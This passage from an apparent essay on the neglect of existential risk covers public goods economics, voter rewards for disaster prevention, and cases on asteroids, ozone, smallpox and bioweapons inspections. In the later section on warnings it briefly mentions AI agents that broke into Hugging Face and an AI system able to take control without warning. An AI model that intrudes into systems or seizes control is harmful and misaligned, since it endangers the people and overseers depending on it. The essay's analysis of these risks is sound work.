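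Barrett also treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released anywhere threatens everyone. Suppose nine countries each have a 0.1% chance per year of letting an engineered pathogen escape, and a tenth has a 5% chance. The total risk is about 5.9%. Eliminating the risk in all nine careful countries would lower the total to 5%, while halving the risk in the tenth would lower it to 3.4%. The nine would therefore do better to pay for safer laboratories in the tenth country than to improve their own. But Barrett expects countries to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

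Other dangerous technologies pose problems that combine these types. One laboratory might discover a reliable way to control advanced AI systems, and everyone could then use it, so the discovery is a best-shot good. Persuading every developer to use it, or to stop work that is too dangerous, is a weakest-link problem. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, meaning agreements about what states should not do.

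### People who are not yet born

Bostrom observed that even a world government would do too little, because most of the people it would protect are not yet born. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh calls extinction "the ultimate market failure" for the same reason. Future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages.

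This makes free riding worse. Suppose only a tenth of the $50 billion benefit in the example goes to people alive today. The living citizens of a small country then get back $50 million for their $1 billion, instead of $500 million. Even in the large country, living citizens get back only $1.25 billion, instead of $12.5 billion.

Governments can borrow to make future taxpayers pay for prevention. In 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds, mostly for flood defences, which left later taxpayers to pay much of the cost. But future taxpayers cannot reward the politicians who borrowed to protect them, or stop a government from borrowing for something else.

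Leigh summarises the problem as

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

where M is the effort put into reducing the risk, MSB is the benefit to society of a little more effort, and MPB is the benefit to whoever makes it. The gap has five causes in Leigh's account, and the first two are the interests of unborn people and free riding among countries.

The third is that companies and states invest too much in developing dangerous capabilities and too little in developing defences. Leigh treats the probability of extinction as depending on both. The imbalance arises because whoever builds a dangerous capability can profit from it or gain a strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of a defence goes to rivals and future generations.

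The fourth reason is uncertainty. Insurers know how likely house fires are from records of past fires, but nobody has such records for extinction, so officials may underestimate the risk. This reason is weaker than the others because estimates based on little evidence can also be too high. Leigh replies that uncertainty should make us more cautious when we would have no chance to learn from a mistake.

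The fifth reason is that prevention brings politicians little credit. If it works, the disaster doesn't happen, so they have nothing to show for the money. Individual voters also gain almost nothing by studying global risks, because they have little influence over them. Political scientists have tested whether voters fail to reward prevention, mainly by studying natural disasters in the United States.

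### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether the president's party gained votes where the federal government had spent more on disasters in the previous three years. They compared more than 3,000 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

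Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and training for emergency crews, brought no such gain. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and even allowing for the margin of error, any gain was at most about a sixth as large as the one from relief. Over this period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

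Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Counties that had received more preparedness spending suffered less damage later, and Healy and Malhotra calculated that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within four years and $15 in total. The statistical error in their estimate implies a range of about $3 to $27 for the total. The $15 is also an average over the projects the government funded, so if it chose the most urgent ones, the next dollar would prevent less. Healy and Malhotra do not know the best balance between relief and preparedness, but they are confident that voters' behaviour pushes politicians away from it.

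Impatience does not seem to explain the result. Relief won about as many votes over three years as in the year before an election, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term. Who got the money mattered more. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not when it paid for public work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded a larger share.

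Rational voters can behave like this too. *Learning about Voter Rationality* uses a model to show that disasters can change votes even if people care only about how well politicians will govern. A disaster lets voters learn about the person in charge, because a fast relief effort is a sign of competence. They learn very little from a new levee in a dry year.

In the model in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019), rational voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention, re-elect them anyway, and would punish one who spent more. The key assumption is that voters cannot see politicians' motives.

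As a simplified example, suppose 70 out of 100 politicians are honest and spend heavily on prevention only when it is needed, which is 30% of the time. The other 30 have friends in the construction business and always spend heavily. On average, 21 honest politicians and 30 corrupt ones are spending heavily, so a voter who sees a large budget should suspect corruption. If voters remove the big spenders, honest politicians will stop spending heavily even when the need is real, which makes a large budget an even surer sign of corruption.

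An experiment in *Who Do You Trust?* suggests that people notice such incentives. Players could pay to prevent a simulated disaster, but only their leader knew what prevention cost. They trusted the leader less and paid less when the rules let the leader profit from exaggerating the cost.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do want prevention, contrary to the common view. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. They also asked respondents to judge an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention increased support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. Respondents did not find the risk of corruption a particularly strong reason to prefer relief, which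 is some evidence against the distrust explanation.

Supporting prevention in a survey is easy, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for disasters. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, and legislators may have held some of these votes when a recent disaster had made prevention popular. But the results show that voters will often pay for prevention when asked directly.

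Both sets of findings could be right. Healy and Malhotra studied elections in which many voters may not have known what the government had spent on preparedness, whereas Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had done. If voters value flood defences but never hear about them, presidents win no votes by building them.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. A survey experiment in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues report that the same team also found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short argues that officials who fear punishment for spending on prevention should feel emboldened.

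### After Covid-19

Even when voters notice a danger, governments may not pay to prepare for it. The cost of Covid-19 was obvious, and in September 2021 the White House published a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics. In March 2022 it asked Congress for $88 billion over five years, but Congress did not provide it.

The request came to about $18 billion a year. If Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, the spending would have had to lower the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to just under 0.9% to pay for itself.

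Some regular budgets did rise. BARDA, the US agency that funds the development of emergency vaccines and drugs, received about $560 million in 2020 and about $1 billion in 2024. The government then reversed part of this effort. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization, after having been its largest donor. The government has also tried to cut other prevention, including programmes that help communities withstand natural disasters, according to the think tank CEPR.

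International funding also fell short. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. By late 2024, donors had pledged a total of about $3 billion to a new Pandemic Fund. Much of this money pays for surveillance and laboratories in countries that could not otherwise afford them, so when rich countries give too little, they also leave themselves less protected.

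When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, people still strongly preferred prevention to relief. Support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the drop in support for relief. In 2021, most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government had said the government should have prepared more for a pandemic like Covid-19.

More likely, other concerns took over. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. Asking for one concern instead of two priorities exaggerates the fall, but Healy and Malhotra take it as a sign that even a huge disaster draws attention to preparedness only for a while. If so, politicians risk little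 by refusing to fund preparedness two years after a pandemic, even if most voters would have supported the funding.

### When nobody knows what works

Governments sometimes spend little on prevention because they have good reason to doubt that it will work or save money. Campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed. The yellow fever campaign ended after researchers discovered that monkeys also carried the disease. When Barrett wrote in 2006, it was unclear whether eradicating polio would save money. Most of the savings would come from ending vaccination, but the live virus in one of the main vaccines can spread and cause new outbreaks after vaccination stops.

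Doubt can also be mistaken, or an excuse. The American health department said it ended the mRNA projects because the vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections, but many vaccine researchers disagreed.

The value of prevention is less certain for existential risks than for natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because thousands of counties had suffered floods and storms. Nobody has comparable data on biological weapons treaties or AI safety research. Jones's estimates of the best yearly budget range from nothing to trillions of dollars, partly because nobody knows how much of the risk the spending would remove.

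American spending on natural disasters suggests that governments spend too little even on prevention they understand well, and so that doubt is not the only obstacle. Engineers had known how to build flood defences for centuries, but before the 1988 election the federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, or 1 cent excluding grants to firefighters that were mostly meant for responding to terrorism.

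Doubt about which measures work probably explains more of the low spending on existential risks. A government could pay for research to find out, which would cost much less than paying for every measure. But that research is also a public good, since every country could use the results.

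## What has led societies to act on a neglected danger?

Governments have sometimes dealt with a danger after neglecting it for years. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, almost every country has stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and smallpox has been eradicated.

Political scientists have two well-known accounts of how a neglected issue gets taken up. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that run more or less independently: the problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. Governments act when the three meet, a moment Kingdon calls a policy window. These windows are short, so the advocates who succeed usually have a proposal ready and are waiting for a problem to attach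 it to.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies the shocks that open some of these windows, which he calls focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland compared several kinds of disaster in the United States and found that a shock did more to change policy when an organised group was ready to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation after each earthquake, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes.

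The two accounts overlap, but they can lead to different predictions about a case. If shocks matter most, action should follow soon after a shock. If proposals and politics matter as much, a shock should achieve little when either is missing, and governments should sometimes act without a shock.

### Asteroids

The astronomer Fletcher Watson warned in 1941 of what a large asteroid could do to the Earth. NASA held its first workshop on the danger 40 years later, soon after scientists had proposed that an impact killed the dinosaurs. Chapman (1998), in the insider's account *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, writes that the participants drafted 90 pages on how to find dangerous asteroids and deflect them, but their chair, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much other work and never finished the report.

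Interest revived in 1989, when a small asteroid passed near the Earth and Chapman published a popular book on cosmic catastrophes with another astronomer, David Morrison. A committee of the House of Representatives told NASA to study the problem. In 1992 NASA's advisers proposed six new telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The telescopes would find 90% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across within 25 years.

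The proposal had hardly any support outside the House science committee, as Morrison recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002). The NASA official in charge thought the search would compete with basic research. Many people suspected that the weapons scientists who wanted to deflect asteroids were looking for work after the Cold War, and columnists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle for raising the subject.

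In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* (Landis, Johnson and Fast) credits the impact with much of the impetus for NASA's search, but at first the impact achieved little. Congress asked for a plan while the fragments were still falling. Shoemaker also chaired the committee that prepared it, and its report was nearly a year late. By then the public had lost interest, control of the House had changed parties, and the staff member who had kept attention on the subject there had left. NASA advised against paying for the search, and Congress held no hearings.

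The comet gave advocates about as good a focusing event as they could have hoped for, but their proposal came after the policy window had closed. This fits Kingdon's account better than one in which the shock is the main cause of action.

Another opportunity came in March 1998, when an astronomer announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028. Other astronomers ruled this out the next day, but the headlines led to hearings, where NASA promised to pursue the goals in Shoemaker's plan. Before the scare, NASA had adopted the goal of finding 90% of kilometre-sized asteroids within ten years and had arranged a meeting that month on how to improve the search. The scare put pressure on officials who had already begun to act, and Shoemaker's existing plan gave them goals they could commit to.

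The remedy had also become cheaper. Astronomers adapted existing telescopes, some of them belonging to the Air Force, instead of building the six new ones. In 1998 experts thought about $4 million a year might be enough to reach the goal in 20 years, but reaching it took only 12.

Congress set a harder goal in 2005, covering every asteroid at least 140 metres across, which is large enough to devastate a region.

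| Diameter | Goal | Share found so far |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 90% by 2008 (reached at the end of 2010) | About 95% |
| 140 m or more | 90% by the end of 2020 | About 45% |
| 45 m to 140 m | None | About 10% |

The first two shares follow from NASA's estimate in *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) that about 50 of the largest group and 14,000 of the second remain undiscovered. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) is the source for the third.

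Smaller asteroids are faint, and old telescopes cannot find enough of them. Mainzer told Congress in *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer* (2025) that NASA missed the 2020 deadline for finding them because nobody had deployed sensitive enough instruments. An earlier review posted by NOIRLab, the American centre for ground-based astronomy, found that the government had set the goal without funding the survey.

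Mainzer leads NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. Funding shortages raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The builders have since made up some of the time, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory now expects a launch no earlier than September 2027 (*NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape*, 2026). The telescope should complete the survey after operating for 10 to 12 years, nearly two decades late.

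A lack of public support has not been the main obstacle to planetary defence. In a 2023 poll, six in ten Americans called watching for dangerous asteroids a top priority for NASA. Yet in May 2025 the agency's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant. NASA also expects planetary defence funding to fall sharply after 2027 and has no further discovery or deflection mission planned, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*.

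Some of the delay is defensible. The search for the largest asteroids dealt with most of the danger to civilisation, and a smaller asteroid would destroy a city or a region. The case for finishing the survey is therefore closer to the case for flood defences than to that for preventing extinction.

NASA has also shown that it can move an asteroid. In September 2022 it crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moonlet 151 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about 33 minutes. A European probe reached the pair in November 2026 and photographed a crater as wide as Dimorphos itself, according to the *Newsletter December 2026* of ESA's NEO Coordination Centre (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that officials still have no means of deflection ready to use. Chapman argued in 1998 that keeping one on the launch pad would not be worth the cost. Astronomers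 can predict a known asteroid's path decades ahead, which leaves time to build a defence. The astronomer Carl Sagan worried that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine. They warned that the chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but interest then faded as scientists lowered their estimates of the damage. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit CFC production.

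Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had set the ozone hole aside because nobody had yet proved what caused it, though public alarm about it probably helped. The hole's effect as a focusing event is easier to see after 1987, when researchers confirmed that chlorine caused it and governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

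The United States had good reason to act even if nobody else did. The official analysis estimated that acting alone would cost $21 billion and bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in benefits, 65 times the cost, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths over more than a century. If other countries joined, the estimated benefits rose to about $3.6 trillion.

The cost was low because companies could replace CFCs. Many of the replacements did not yet exist, and regulation helped to produce them. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

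Other countries might still have let the Americans pay. The treaty discouraged this by banning members from trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with non-members. The earlier example of 100 countries, in which each contributor lost $500 million, shows how this can work. Suppose each country also gains $1 billion a year from trade in certain goods, spread evenly among the other 99, and that members refuse to trade these goods with non-members. If few others have joined, a new member loses most of this gain as well as the $500 million. But once 75 others have joined, a country loses $758 million by staying out and only $742 million by joining, so the rest have reason to join.

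The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol made high initial membership likely by having the treaty take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, had ratified it. Their threat to restrict trade with non-members was also believable, because the restrictions would help members by keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. China and India held out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying, and every country has since joined. In 2022, a United Nations panel projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

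### Smallpox

The head of the World Health Organization proposed a global campaign against smallpox in 1953, but its member states rejected the idea as too complicated. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a campaign again in 1958. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had eliminated the disease across its huge territory but travellers kept bringing it back, and that a new freeze-dried vaccine could survive tropical heat. The members agreed in 1959, but gave the campaign almost no money. The organisation was already running a campaign to eradicate malaria, which had strong American support.

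In 1966 the members of the World Health Organization approved, by a margin of two votes, a budget of $2.4 million a year to eradicate smallpox. The director-general, Marcelino Candau, doubted that eradication was possible. When the expanded campaign began the next year, smallpox was infecting at least 10 million people a year and killing about 2 million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

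The campaign cost about $300 million, and the infected countries paid around two-thirds of it. It saved the world more than $1 billion a year in vaccination, quarantine and medical care, so it repaid its cost in about four months, even excluding the value of the lives saved.

Kingdon's account explains the 1966 decision to eradicate smallpox better than any sudden event does. Smallpox had been killing people for centuries, and 1966 was not an unusual year. But the vaccine had improved, the Soviet Union had recently returned to the World Health Organization and wanted a project to lead, and President Lyndon Johnson had offered American help in 1965. Much of the method came after the decision. In Nigeria in late 1966, health workers who were short of vaccine stopped the disease by vaccinating only people around each outbreak, and the campaign then adopted this approach elsewhere.

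### Inspecting for biological weapons

A disaster cannot focus attention in the way Birkland describes if a government can hide what happened. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from making or keeping biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued over the cause until Russia admitted the truth in 1992.

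Governments began negotiating a system of inspections in 1995, and by 2001 they had a long draft. In July of that year the United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Within three months, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The attack was sudden, frightening and public, and a detailed proposal already existed. Yet in December the United States tried to end the negotiations altogether. It spent new money on vaccines, drugs and detection instead.

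The 2001 anthrax attack made biological weapons a more urgent problem but did not strengthen the case for inspections. The FBI later concluded that the sender worked at an American army laboratory. Inspections also face a serious technical objection, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon. Supporters reply that inspections would at least make cheating riskier. Cheating on the ozone treaty is much easier to detect, since scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

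Countries set up another working group on strengthening the convention in 2022. CBW Events, which follows the negotiations, reported "modest progress" at the group's February 2026 session (*The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026). The next session, in August, ended with only a brief procedural report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The last session is scheduled for 7–11 December (UN, 2026). CBW Events also points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention some of the credit. The convention's share of the credit is hard to judge, because many governments also doubted that the weapons were useful.

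### What the successes had in common

| | Visible warning | Remedy | Who had to act | Prepared group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Comet impact on Jupiter, then a false alarm | Adapted telescopes, at a few million dollars a year | One American agency | Astronomers with a costed plan |
| Ozone | Hole over Antarctica | Substitutes that companies could develop | A few large producers, then everyone | Atmospheric scientists and environmental officials |
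| Smallpox | Millions of cases a year | Heat-resistant vaccine | Every infected country, with help from a few donors | Soviet and international health officials |
| Biological weapons inspections | Hidden leak in 1979, letters in 2001 | None that governments agreed would work | Every country with suitable laboratories | Diplomats with a detailed draft |

The failed case had a prepared group and, by late 2001, a visible warning. But it lacked a remedy that the main countries trusted, and no small group of countries could provide one for the rest. Eradicating smallpox also required action in many countries, but each gained directly from having fewer infections at home. Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, though they do show that a warning and a plan are not always enough.

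### When the first disaster may be the last

Nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, so any warning has to come from a smaller event or from somewhere else. The asteroid case is encouraging because nobody on Earth had to die for people to be warned; the warnings came from a comet hitting another planet and from an astronomer's mistake.

Whether other dangers will give such a warning depends on how often their smaller accidents happen. Suppose each year there is a 5% chance of an accident that people survive and learn from, and a 0.5% chance of one that nobody survives. The survivable accident then has about a 91% chance of coming first. If both have a 0.5% chance, that falls to 50%. Engineered pathogens may produce smaller outbreaks first, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did limited damage. But an accident that people survive can also reassure them, and an AI system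 capable of taking control might give no sign beforehand.

Acting on the warning also takes time. Astronomers needed about 16 years after the Jupiter impact to find 90% of the largest asteroids. At a risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of a fatal accident over 16 years is about 8%.

Engineered pandemics and advanced AI also lack a complete remedy that experts agree on. Preparation is easier to provide in advance than such a remedy. When NASA was paying only a quarter of the costs of Spacewatch, an early asteroid search in Arizona, private donors paid most of the rest. Donors can support a group like this for years before an opportunity to act arises, though most of the benefit may depend on an opportunity that never comes.

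### The cases that nobody studies

People know about the ozone treaty and the end of smallpox because these efforts succeeded. A condition that all the successes share explains little if most of the failures share it too. Failures are harder to find, and no one could have written the history of a danger that left no survivors. In the late 1960s, a class of engineering students at MIT worked out how to stop an asteroid on course for the Earth. Their plan led to no action, and it would be even less well known today if others had not taken up the subject later.

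Hindsight also makes the conditions look clearer than they were. In 1959, anyone using the conditions in the table to choose between the two campaigns would probably have chosen malaria. The disease was killing huge numbers of people and seemed to have the better remedy. Health officials had a cheap insecticide and a detailed plan, and the United States was paying for much of the work. But mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide, and in 1969 the organisation gave up on eradicating malaria worldwide.

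## Why do individuals take up these problems or pass them over?

The asteroid plan that NASA adopted in 1998 existed because a few astronomers had spent years working on a danger that other people found funny. Most people who hear about a risk of extinction do nothing about it. They may not think extinction would be especially bad, they may see no way for one person to help, or they may expect someone else to deal with it. The evidence on these explanations comes mostly from surveys and small experiments.

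### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned Parfit's thought experiment into a survey. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. (Parfit's figure was 99%, but they thought recovery would seem more plausible after 80%.) People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dead or that between 80% dead and everyone dead.

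Parfit expected most people to choose the first, and they did. The researchers then tried other versions of the question on different people. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The researchers reminded a third group to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. They told the last group that any surviving humanity would eventually live in a world without war, crime or sadness.

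The table shows how many people thought the second difference was greater, meaning that extinction is far worse than near-extinction.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
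| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |
| People in the study | 1,251 | 855 | 196 | 71 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths, which are nearly as numerous in the smaller catastrophe, and overlook the future. The results with the reminder support the claim that people overlook the future, but half of the British group and about 60% of the Americans who read it still chose the first difference. Some of them may disagree with Parfit. The promise of a wonderful future is a less fair test, because it makes both the smaller catastrophe look better and extinction look worse.

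People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to agree with Parfit. This correlation doesn't show that thinking for longer would change anyone's mind.

These results explain less of the neglect than they seem to. A catastrophe that killed 80% of people would kill more than 6 billion, and most work to prevent extinction would also help prevent such a catastrophe. Someone who cares only about the immediate deaths still has good reason to support that work.

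*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) extended the research with five studies of American and Chinese adults. About two-thirds said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. The earlier team had found that 78% of Americans called extinction bad, but had not offered "neither" as an answer.

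The public doesn't think the risk of human extinction is tiny. The median estimate for this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants, compared with 6% in an earlier survey of 80 specialists. *Public opinion about existential risk*, an older online survey of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5% for the next 100 years. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of the Americans they surveyed thought humanity could reduce the risk.

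### Large numbers and small contributions

People often respond weakly to the size of a problem. In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. On average they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They may have pictured a single oil-soaked bird and chosen an amount based on how it made them feel. Critics point out that the survey also told people what share of all the birds each number represented, and that even the largest was only about 2%.

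Coleman and colleagues tested whether comparing human extinction with a smaller disaster would make its scale clearer. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them had first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Making this comparison lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it had almost no effect on how people chose between spending on extinction prevention and on other issues, such as healthcare and education.

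In another experiment, a short course taught people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The course didn't change their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. One reason to doubt this is that the untrained groups in the two experiments averaged 0.54 and −0.68 on the same scale, which ran from −3 for the other issues to +3 for preventing extinction. That difference is much larger than the effect of either lesson, so the answers may depend heavily on what people have just read.

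A contribution can also feel too small to matter. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save from a disease to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People seemed to judge the grant by the share of the problem it would solve. By that standard, cutting the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point looks almost worthless, although it would on average save 80,000 of the people now alive.

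But people who doubt that they can help are not always making this mistake. Coleman's participants rated governments' ability to reduce the risk at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and ordinary citizens' ability at 3.0. Most citizens have no relevant skills and little money to give, so the low score may be accurate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky collected many such findings in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks* (2008), a few years before psychologists discovered that many well-known experiments gave different results when repeated. Several of the biases in the survey have held up:

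- **Anchoring**, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, was one of the strongest effects when 36 research groups repeated a set of classic experiments in 2014.
- **Hindsight bias**, in which people who know what happened think it was more predictable than it was, has also survived replication.
- **The conjunction fallacy**, in which people find a detailed story more likely than one part of it, is still easy to produce, though its size depends on the wording.
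- **The affect heuristic**, in which people who like a technology also judge it less risky, appeared again when researchers repeated a leading experiment.

Many later surveys support a weaker form of scope insensitivity, in which people pay more to solve a larger problem, but much less than in proportion to its size. Yudkowsky also reported that people's views became more extreme after they read arguments on both sides of an issue. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no such backlash in three large experiments published in 2020, where people's views mostly moved slightly towards the evidence they read.

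Even the reliable biases don't all lead people to neglect extinction. The conjunction fallacy could make a vivid story about killer robots seem more likely than it is.

### Waiting for someone else

Suppose the lamp for the dark stairwell costs only £2 and is still worth £10 to each household. Each household would now rather buy it than stay in the dark, but would like it even better if a neighbour bought it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

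Let b be the benefit to each of N people if anyone acts, c the cost to whoever does, and q the chance that any one person does nothing. Someone who acts gets b − c. Someone who waits gets b if at least one of the others acts, which is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. If everyone is alike and they cannot coordinate, the equilibrium is the value of q that makes acting and waiting equally good:

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

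The chance that nobody acts is then

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

With two households, each buys the lamp with a probability of 80%, and the stairwell stays dark 4% of the time. With six, each buys it with a probability of about 28%, and the stairwell stays dark 14% of the time. The chance of a dark stairwell rises with the number of households but never exceeds 20%, which is the ratio of the cost to the benefit.

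Experiments support only half of this prediction. In a 2017 study by Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith, people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer. Real emergencies look similar. Yudkowsky's survey cited classic experiments in which people were less likely to help when others were present. But Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in to help in about nine in ten. Someone was more likely to help when more bystanders were present.

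Few people know how much others are doing to prevent extinction, whereas a bystander can see whether anyone has stepped in. Coleman's American participants thought the world spent 2% of its income on reducing the risk, or about $2 trillion a year, and wanted it to spend 11%. Actual spending on AI safety, pandemics, nuclear security and asteroids is far below 2%. People are bad at guessing very small percentages, so we shouldn't take the 2% estimate too literally. But anyone who believes an effort on that scale already exists has less reason to join it.

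### Worry and priority

The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. Most voters think the Trump administration and Congress take the risks too lightly, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

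Fewer people vote on the issue. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the results of an October survey of 1,119 adults, who could name several issues as among the most important to their vote:

| Issue | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Healthcare | 69% |
| Iran war | 64% |
| AI | 35% |

In a different poll a few weeks earlier, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed its development. A politician might lose few votes by ignoring that majority, just as presidents gain few by building flood defences.

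Even so, 35% is a lot for an issue that hardly featured in elections a few years ago. It is unclear how much of it is about extinction. In March, seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and in September 72% opposed building an AI data centre in their community.

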